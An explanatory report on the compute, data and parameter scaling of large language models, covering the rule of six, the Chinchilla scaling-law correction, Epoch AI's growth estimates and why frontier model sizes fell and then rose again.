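# Training compute, dataset size and model size: which of them can keep growing?

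## What are training compute, dataset size and model size, and how are they linked?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running text through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Three quantities describe the scale of training. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training. *Dataset size* is the amount of text or other data the model learns from. *Model size* is the number of parameters.

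In the ordinary way of training a language model, training compute is very nearly proportional to dataset size multiplied by model size. A common forecast holds that compute will keep growing while the other two level off, but that can happen only if developers find another use for the extra compute.

### What the counts include

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. It measures an amount of work, not speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second.

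Some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. In a *dense* model, every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text. A *mixture of experts* contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all the numbers it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on any one piece. In *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese developer Moonshot describes its model of the same name, which has 384 experts and activates 8 of them at a time, along with one more that every piece of text passes through. The model stores 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion, about 3 percent, on each piece. "Model size" below means total parameters unless the text specifies otherwise.

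A dataset's text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Unique tokens* are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. *Training tokens* are the tokens the model processes in training, including repeats. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset, so training tokens equal unique tokens times epochs.

The number of tokens in a dataset and the number a model trains on can differ a lot within a single run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) lists how many times DeepMind's Chinchilla model went through each of its data sources. Wikipedia made up 1 percent of the 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 14 billion, but the model went through it 3.4 times, so it supplied only about 4 billion unique tokens. The model trained on only three quarters of the books collection.

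Published dataset sizes differ in whether they count repeated data, so they are not always comparable. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, which draws on a version of the research group Epoch AI's database of models, counts each example once, however often the model sees it. Developers' technical reports often give training tokens instead, which include repeats. Forecasts that data will run out concern unique tokens, while the cost of a run depends on training tokens.

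### The rule of six

A short formula connects the three quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from an operation count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the model multiplies each active parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, so it does two operations per parameter per token. Training also requires a backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token, twice as many as the forward pass, because at every layer it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the signals passing between layers. Together the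 two passes take about six.

The largest piece of computation the formula leaves out is attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, but leaving it out hardly matters at the short text lengths of ordinary training. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the computation more fully for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1 percent below the formula's estimate to 10 percent above it.

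Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, allows a check at a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same calculation for Kimi K2, using its active parameters, gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
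|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Kimi K2 has more than twice as many total parameters as the Llama model and was trained on almost the same amount of text, but took about a thirteenth of the compute. Mistakenly using its total parameters in the formula would give 9.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 32 times the correct figure.

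The inactive parameters still improve a model's predictions. Moonshot's researchers trained small models with the same number of active parameters but different numbers of experts, and the loss (a measure of prediction error) fell as the number of experts rose. A model with one expert in 48 active needed 1.69 times less compute to reach a given loss than a model with one in 8 active. Adding experts makes the system more complicated to train and run. This design already weakens the link between model size and compute, because developers can increase total parameters with almost no extra arithmetic.

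Training compute, dataset size and model size remain closely linked when model size is measured in active parameters. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues note in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the formula makes the growth rate of compute equal to the growth rate of parameters plus the growth rate of data. If compute grows and either parameters or data does not, the other must grow as fast as compute.

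### How to divide a compute budget

For a given amount of compute, the formula sets the product of model size and dataset size, but not either one separately. A developer can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text, and one of those models will predict better than the other.

The loss measures how well a language model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 1.82, with natural logarithms, corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 16 percent (as a geometric average).

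Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls smoothly, along power laws, as parameters, data or compute increase. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters cut the loss by only about 5 percent. They concluded that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to train a very large model and end training long before its loss stops falling. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.73, and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model about five times bigger and use less than twice as much text.

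Developers took this approach, making models larger without adding much training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, but all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer from more than 400 training runs. They described the loss with this equation:

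L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly random. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their runs. If N is small relative to D, A/N^α dominates and adding text reduces the loss only a little; if D is small relative to N, B/D^β dominates and adding parameters reduces it only a little.

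Finding the best split is then a short exercise in calculus, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the equation, differentiate with respect to N, and set the result to zero. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

In words, one percent more parameters would help exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

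N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

When α and β are about equal, both exponents are about one half, so parameters and tokens each grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the ratio between them barely changes.

The DeepMind group found this with three methods, which gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, far from Kaplan's 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a training setting. The learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan's group used one fixed schedule for runs of every length, which made the short runs look worse than they needed to and weakened the case for training on more data. Kaplan's models were also mostly much smaller, and the best size does not follow a perfectly straight line as compute grows.

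Two direct tests support the newer split. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained one model of the size given by Kaplan's law (4.74 billion parameters) and one of the size given by their own (2.80 billion), and the smaller model ended with the lower loss. They then used roughly Gopher's compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against 60.0 percent for Gopher. This comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and because these were the only two runs at that scale. But the optimiser alone is unlikely to explain why a model a quarter of the size did better on almost every benchmark.

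### The error in Chinchilla's fit

One of the three methods gave results that did not quite match the others. The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published for their equation implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but they had trained Chinchilla on 20.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They had no access to the original runs, so they recovered 240 of them from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and fitted the equation again. The original constants fitted these points badly. The original error bars were also too narrow to be right, since they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One fault was that the fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early (DeepMind's researchers confirmed this). The other was that the original paper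 rounded the constant β from 0.2849 to 0.28, a small change that matters once D is in the hundreds of billions.

The corrected law is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and its best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. So the correction rescued the headline result, and the equation now agrees with the model that made it famous. With Gopher's compute of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the corrected constants give a best model of about 72 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is nearly Chinchilla.

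They also show that too much of Gopher's training compute went into model size and too little into data. Its limited size added about 0.05 to its loss, while its limited data added about 0.13. For Chinchilla, the two terms are about 0.08 each.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not hold outside these experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical fits, not universal theorems, and Meta's experience supports this. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's team fitted a scaling law to its own data and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. At the same compute, the corrected Chinchilla constants would have given about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues cite other work in which the best ratio shifted with the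 quality of the text. The finding that model size and data should grow at about the same rate has held up better. But it only describes how to reach a given loss with the least training compute, and developers often depart from it on purpose, training small models for longer because they are cheaper to run.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, parameters and tokens each grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold a year, under the Chinchilla split. (Under Kaplan's, parameters would grow 3.2-fold and tokens 1.5-fold.) After four years, compute would be up 625-fold, and parameters and tokens 25-fold each. A developer starting from Llama 3.1 405B would then have a dense model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 390 trillion tokens.

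### Spending compute when size and data stand still

Under this recipe, a limit on data also limits compute. If the right ratio is 20 tokens per parameter and a developer has only 15.6 trillion unique tokens, the best model for one pass over them has 780 billion parameters. Training it takes 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what Llama 3.1 405B took. Using more compute would mean changing the ratio or repeating data. The forecast that compute will grow while dataset size and model size stay level therefore implies that developers will train their models in some other way.

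To see what the other ways are, it helps to write out the whole bill:

total training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × unique tokens × epochs + reinforcement learning + generation of synthetic data

The product at the front is the compute for *pre-training*, the first and usually longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token. Two of its factors can rise even if total parameters and unique tokens stay fixed. Developers can repeat the data. Four passes over Kimi K2's tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3.0 × 10²⁴. They can also activate more of the model for each token. If Kimi K2 used all of its parameters for every token, pre-training would take 32 times as much compute, though that wouldn't guarantee a much better model. The loss equation can't show how much repetition would help either, because its D stands for tokens that are almost all new to the model.

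*Reinforcement learning* is later training in which the model produces answers or actions and a score determines how to adjust it. The model learns largely from its own output, so the stock of human writing doesn't directly limit the amount of training text. Generating a token takes a forward pass, roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from that token takes about another 6. At 8 FLOP per active parameter, Kimi K2 would have to generate and learn from nearly 12 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training did. Long answers take more compute per token than this estimate, because attention is no longer negligible. Moonshot's team calculated that doubling the number of attention units in Kimi K2 would raise the compute needed to run it by 83 percent on a text of 128,000 tokens, so attention accounts for most of the arithmetic at that length.

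The last item covers *synthetic data*, training data that a model writes or rewrites. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter of the model that writes it, and training on that token takes 6 per active parameter of the model being trained. If the two models are equally large, writing the data adds a third to the compute needed for one training pass over it. Writing takes a major share of the compute when the model that writes is much bigger than the one being trained, or when developers discard most of the output and keep the best.

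Synthetic data also makes it harder to count unique tokens. Kimi K2's corpus includes passages that a model rephrased from existing documents. These passages are new strings of tokens, but they mostly repeat information from the originals. Whether dataset size has levelled off can depend on whether such text is counted.

### Where the forecast came from

The part about model size goes back to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who spoke at an MIT event in April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release. According to TechCrunch's report, quoted by Meyer (2023) in *Fortune*, Altman thought that AI had reached "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that developers would "make them better in other ways". The Decoder and Futurism drew on the same report for Altman's comparison with the chip industry of the 1990s and 2000s, when manufacturers competed over clock speed,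 which phone buyers now ignore.

Altman complained that parameter count got too much attention as a measure of progress. He conceded, as Futurism notes, that the counts might keep rising anyway. People often remember his remarks as a stronger claim, that models would stop growing.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, gave the best-known statement of the part about data in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference was honouring a paper that Sutskever had written ten years earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*). Sutskever said that pre-training "as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. The trade publication Computing also quotes these words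 in *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. Sutskever's reason was that compute keeps growing, but "the data is not growing because we have but one internet". Sutskever called data the fossil fuel of AI and thought that the field had reached "peak data".

The forecast joins these two statements, which were made twenty months apart. Altman's remark was about parameters, and Sutskever's argument was about human text. Sutskever took the growth of compute as a premise and attributed it to better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters. Strictly, only the hardware and the clusters add operations. A better algorithm gets more learning out of the same number of operations, a gain that Ho and colleagues count separately, as "effective compute".

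## How fast has training compute grown, and how good is the evidence?

The forecast assumes that training compute grows, and nearly all the measurements behind that assumption come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. Its public database covers more than 3,700 machine-learning models from 1950 on, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Developers now seldom publish the compute used to train their largest models, so most of the recent figures are estimates by outsiders.

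Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, gives a 90 percent interval of 4- to 6-fold a year. The difference compounds, so over five years 4-fold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and 6-fold growth by nearly 8,000.

### Which models count

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* defines "frontier" models as language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Only 42 models since 2020 qualified in that analysis.

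An earlier study by Epoch AI, with data up to May 2024, used broader groups. A *notable* model is one that set a record on a recognised benchmark, collected more than 1,000 citations, mattered historically or had many users. A frontier model in that study was any model, language or not, among the ten largest at its release. The growth rate depends a good deal on the group:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
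|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest of any kind | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The 9.5-fold annual growth in language models' training compute was mostly catch-up. These models started small in 2017, when researchers in other fields were already running much larger training jobs, and reached the overall frontier around the time of GPT-3 in 2020. Their growth then slowed to about 5-fold a year.

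Growth in the training compute of the ten largest models of any kind also slowed around 2018. Epoch's researchers suggest that developers had been running experiments far smaller than their hardware allowed, and that growth became harder once they had used that spare capacity and needed large dedicated clusters. They aren't confident in this explanation, and the size of the slowdown depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing systems, which used an enormous amount of compute for their time. Including them lowers the estimate of growth after 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year.

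The study recommended summarizing the growth as 4- to 5-fold a year. The researchers checked this rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. The projection would put the largest model at between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out, and between 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ when Google's Gemini Ultra did. The institute's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall within those ranges.

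This test is weaker than it sounds because both models were in the data used to calculate the growth rates. Using only models from before GPT-3's release, the researchers found that compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. A forecaster with those two rates in 2020 could have predicted anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a nearly ninefold range that probably includes the true figure.

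### How outsiders estimate a training run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the methods for estimating training compute. If a developer publishes the numbers of parameters and training tokens, the researchers count operations with the rule of six, using only active parameters for a mixture of experts. They prefer this method because it needs the fewest guesses.

If they know only the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, each chip's peak speed and *utilization*, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. The documentation uses OpenAI's image model ImageGPT as an example. OpenAI reported that training took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, each of which can do 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With 86,400 seconds in a day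 and 30 percent utilization, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

For some models neither kind of detail is public. The researchers then fit a curve of benchmark score against compute for models whose compute is known, and use it to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

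Each record in the database has a confidence label that represents a 90 percent interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. Llama 3.1 405B has published figures, so its compute estimate has little room for error. GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a speculative estimate, because OpenAI disclosed neither its hardware nor its training time and the researchers relied on secondhand reports of both.

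Other models have no compute estimate. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), only 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023 had a compute figure. Epoch's database also misses models that developers never reveal, and adds the rest only after a delay.

### Working out a growth rate by hand

A yearly growth rate needs only two models and the time between them:

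growth per year = (later compute / earlier compute)^(1/years)

GPT-4 (March 2023) used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) used about 5 × 10²⁶. Compute therefore grew 23.8-fold in 28 months, or 3.9-fold a year, which is just below the official interval.

Other pairs of models give quite different answers:

| Start | End | Months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 28 | 3.9-fold |
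| GPT-4 | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) | 23 | 5.0-fold |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 62 | 4.2-fold |
| Gemini Ultra | Grok-3 | 14 | 6.7-fold |

Grok-3 and Grok 4 came out five months apart with nearly the same estimated compute, but ending the interval at Grok-3 instead of Grok 4 raises the calculated growth rate from 3.9 to 5.0. Growth rates calculated over short intervals are the least reliable, because one unusually large run at the end dominates the result.

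Errors in the estimates matter as much as the choice of models. If the figure for GPT-4 is wrong by a factor of 3, the growth rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 could be anywhere from 2.4-fold to 6.2-fold a year. An error of a factor of 30 would make the calculation useless.

The estimate for Grok 4 is also soft. Epoch AI puts the run at 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and a cost of $490 million, based largely on statements by xAI that the researchers call often vague. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual 30 to 50 percent utilization, those hours yield 2.7 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat less than the 5 × 10²⁶ in the headline. Growth since GPT-4 would then be 3.0- to 3.7-fold a year. (Faster 8-bit arithmetic in part of the run could explain the difference.)

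The official trend is more reliable than any of these pairs because it is a line fitted to dozens of models, so independent errors partly cancel. An error that multiplies every estimate by the same factor, such as two, doesn't change the growth rate.

Errors that change over time are the worrying kind, and benchmark-based estimates are prone to them. Developers keep getting better scores from the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute used to train newer ones. For this reason, the institute's researchers declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores.

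### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

The database's training compute column includes pre-training and the compute used to train any existing model that the developer built on. A separate column covers fine-tuning, defined as any distinct later phase that starts from a pretrained model. Taken literally, that definition puts most reinforcement learning in the fine-tuning column. But the institute's articles about particular models count both stages as training compute, so it isn't always clear what a given total includes.

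Leaving post-training out of compute estimates hardly mattered until late 2024. Most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Post-training's share then began to rise. OpenAI's first reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. Epoch AI assumed that this extra training took between 1 and 30 percent of the base model's compute. Leaving out 30 percent is a small error beside a factor of 3, but the error would become large if reinforcement learning came to use about as much compute as pre-training.

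The documentation has no rule for synthetic data. The GPT-5 article leaves open whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a large model that wrote its training data. Counting at least the compute used to generate the data has a precedent. Most of the compute recorded for the two AlphaGo systems went into simulating games for them to learn from, and those are the models the researchers removed because they distorted the trend.

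The totals leave out experiments and failed attempts, which take a great deal of compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. The institute's ranges for GPT-4.5, by far OpenAI's largest run of the period, imply a cost of $130 million to $1.2 billion, so it used at most about a quarter of that budget.

FLOP counts also treat all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore get more FLOP from the same chips in the same time.

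### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the publication Transformer. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely, even within Epoch AI's records. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently inferred from benchmark scores. Its study of OpenAI's spending instead gives a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilization, the middle of those ranges gives about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the listed figure and 13 times GPT-4's.

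The higher number is more plausible. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explaining that the company had to spread the training over several clusters because it was "aiming for another 10x jump" and no single cluster had enough compute. Also, inferring a model's compute from its scores gives too low an answer if the model scores worse than its compute would predict. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

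Epoch AI attributes the drop in training compute with GPT-5 to a change in which stage of training gained most from extra compute. Around September 2024, developers found ways to scale up *post-training*, the stages after pre-training, which centre on reinforcement learning. Post-training was only about 1 percent of the total, so tripling it added little, yet it helped at least as much as tripling pre-training. Epoch roughly estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training by a factor of ten and still match the old performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million.

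This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 or train a smaller model until it had used as much compute. The institute argues that OpenAI was short of time. Scaling up post-training requires designing high-quality tasks and data and running many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. So it pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

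A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though the institute is unsure how much that mattered. The institute inferred all of this from outside OpenAI, and the factor of ten is based on limited data and varies from benchmark to benchmark. The account still fits the facts well, partly because it doesn't assume that OpenAI had run out of compute or lost interest in using more. The company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less.

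GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 5-fold a year. Both figures can be right because the largest models weren't always the best. For example, Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta, didn't clearly beat its smaller rivals. The 5-fold figure therefore describes the largest training runs, not the models that most people used in 2025.

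The institute expected this pause to end. Post-training compute was growing so fast, by one estimate 10-fold every four months, that it would soon make up a large share of total training compute. Tripling it would then take nearly as much compute as tripling the total, and developers could get further improvements only by raising total compute again. In September 2025 the researchers predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. They said a shortage of good pre-training data or of tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

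### Has anyone gone beyond Grok 4?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a short Chinese news report, is accurate, the model's training run was the largest in OpenAI's history, with pre-training on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas.

Yet Epoch AI still calls Grok 4 the largest known training run in its summary of findings. The same summary lists a dataset on AI chip users that launched on 9 September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so someone edited the summary after Astra's release. The line about Grok 4 may be out of date. The summary also names an Amazon site built for Anthropic as the largest known AI data center, while the November dashboard names xAI's Colossus 2.

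The estimated growth rate depends on whether any later model used more training compute than Grok 4. If none had by December 2026, growth since GPT-4 would be only 2.3-fold a year. If training compute had instead kept growing 4- to 6-fold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 2.5 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026.

The method used for GPT-4.5 also gives a range for Astra's compute, though the inputs are poorer. The estimate assumes that the GPUs are Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, that utilization was 30 to 50 percent, and that pre-training lasted 90 to 165 days, the same range as for GPT-4.5. On those assumptions, 100,000 GPUs would have done between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is more than Grok 4 but less than the trend requires, and it implies growth of 2.6- to 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4. But "more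 than 100,000" is only a lower limit. With 300,000 chips, about four months of pre-training would put Astra on the trend line, and reinforcement learning would add more compute.

There is even less evidence about the training compute of xAI's next model. The blogger alby13 (2026) reports that Musk announced seven models in training at once at Colossus 2 and said that pre-training the largest would take about two months. Epoch AI estimates that by November the site had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Training one model on all of it for two months at 40 percent utilization would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In April the site was still growing and seven models were sharing it, so each one probably used well below that amount.

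Hardware existed for larger training runs than Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. Twenty come to 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so by December 2025 that site could have repeated Grok 4's training in about five weeks. Epoch AI finds that spending on compute is rising 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The average dollar spent on chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. Together these rates imply that the two companies' total compute is growing roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year, in line with the training trend, although much of that compute is used to serve customers or run experiments.

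Meanwhile, more developers have become secretive about training compute. The institute's mid-2025 list has no compute figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, only a judgement that each probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Benchmark scores had been the best way to estimate compute that developers didn't disclose, but reasoning models raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer, so the old relation between scores and training compute no longer applies to them. Companies that do disclose something tend to give little detail. In a note that Willison (2025) published, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From this, Epoch AI could only estimate that its compute was between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

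The dashboard's trend seems to include little data from 2026. The dashboard puts growth since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5-fold a year, so the trend line would end in autumn 2025. Both figures are rounded, so this is only a rough estimate. The 5-fold rate is therefore good evidence about the years up to Grok 4 but weak evidence about the period since.

Grok 4 seems to have held the record for known training compute for so long mainly because developers now disclose less. OpenAI has very probably trained a model with more compute, and other developers had the means to. But growth may also have slowed, and the few details about Astra fit growth of around 3-fold a year at least as well as 5-fold.

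## Have frontier models stopped getting bigger?

Altman said in April 2023 that the era of giant models was ending, and for about two years he seemed to be right. The leading models of 2024 were probably several times smaller than GPT-4. Models have since grown again, and the largest with published sizes now have more parameters than the usual estimate for GPT-4. But they use only 3 or 4 percent of those parameters on any one token. Active parameter counts, where developers publish them, are still well below their peak.

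### The rise to GPT-4 and the fall after it

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018. Two years later GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many, so parameter counts grew 39-fold a year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had an estimated 1.8 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3, though OpenAI did not publish the number. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 2.3-fold a year, so it had slowed sharply before Altman spoke.

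Even at the slower pace, the largest models would have had about 8 trillion parameters by December 2024. Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* that they had shrunk instead. Erdil began with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The two best at the time were Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion. Both scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, although GPT-4 was probably about 15 times the size of Mistral Large 2 and 26 times the size of Llama 3.3 70B.

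### Estimating size from price and speed

Erdil had to estimate the size of closed models from what customers could see. To generate a token, chips have to fetch the model's active parameters from memory and calculate with them, so a bigger model is slower and more expensive to run. A provider can lower the cost of each token by serving more users at once, but each user then waits longer. A model that is both fast and cheap is therefore probably small.

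| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | not given |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100 to 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to estimate what combinations of price and speed GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it could reach on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. To comfortably deliver more than 100 tokens a second at GPT-4o's price, with some profit for OpenAI, a model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion. Erdil put GPT-4o at around 200 billion and warned that this could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

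Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive. Anthropic might have broken even at that price and speed with a model as big as the original GPT-4, if its setup was very well optimised. Erdil assumed that Anthropic charged well above cost, which meant Sonnet had to be a good deal smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also slowed down little on texts of 100,000 tokens. From this, Erdil put its size at around 400 billion parameters, but called the figure a guess.

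Erdil's argument relies on profit margins that nobody outside the companies knew. It also treats GPT-4o as a scaled-down GPT-4, with the same proportion of active parameters. Thompson (2026), who maintains a large table of model sizes, points out that price is a signal of active parameters. If OpenAI had made GPT-4o sparser than GPT-4, it could have been just as fast and cheap with more total parameters than a scaled-down GPT-4. Erdil's evidence therefore supports a fall in active parameters more strongly than a fall in total parameters.

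### Growth since the end of 2024

Developers of open models soon began adding parameters again, this time in mixture-of-experts models. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists the total and active parameter counts of 94 open models, including successive generations from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

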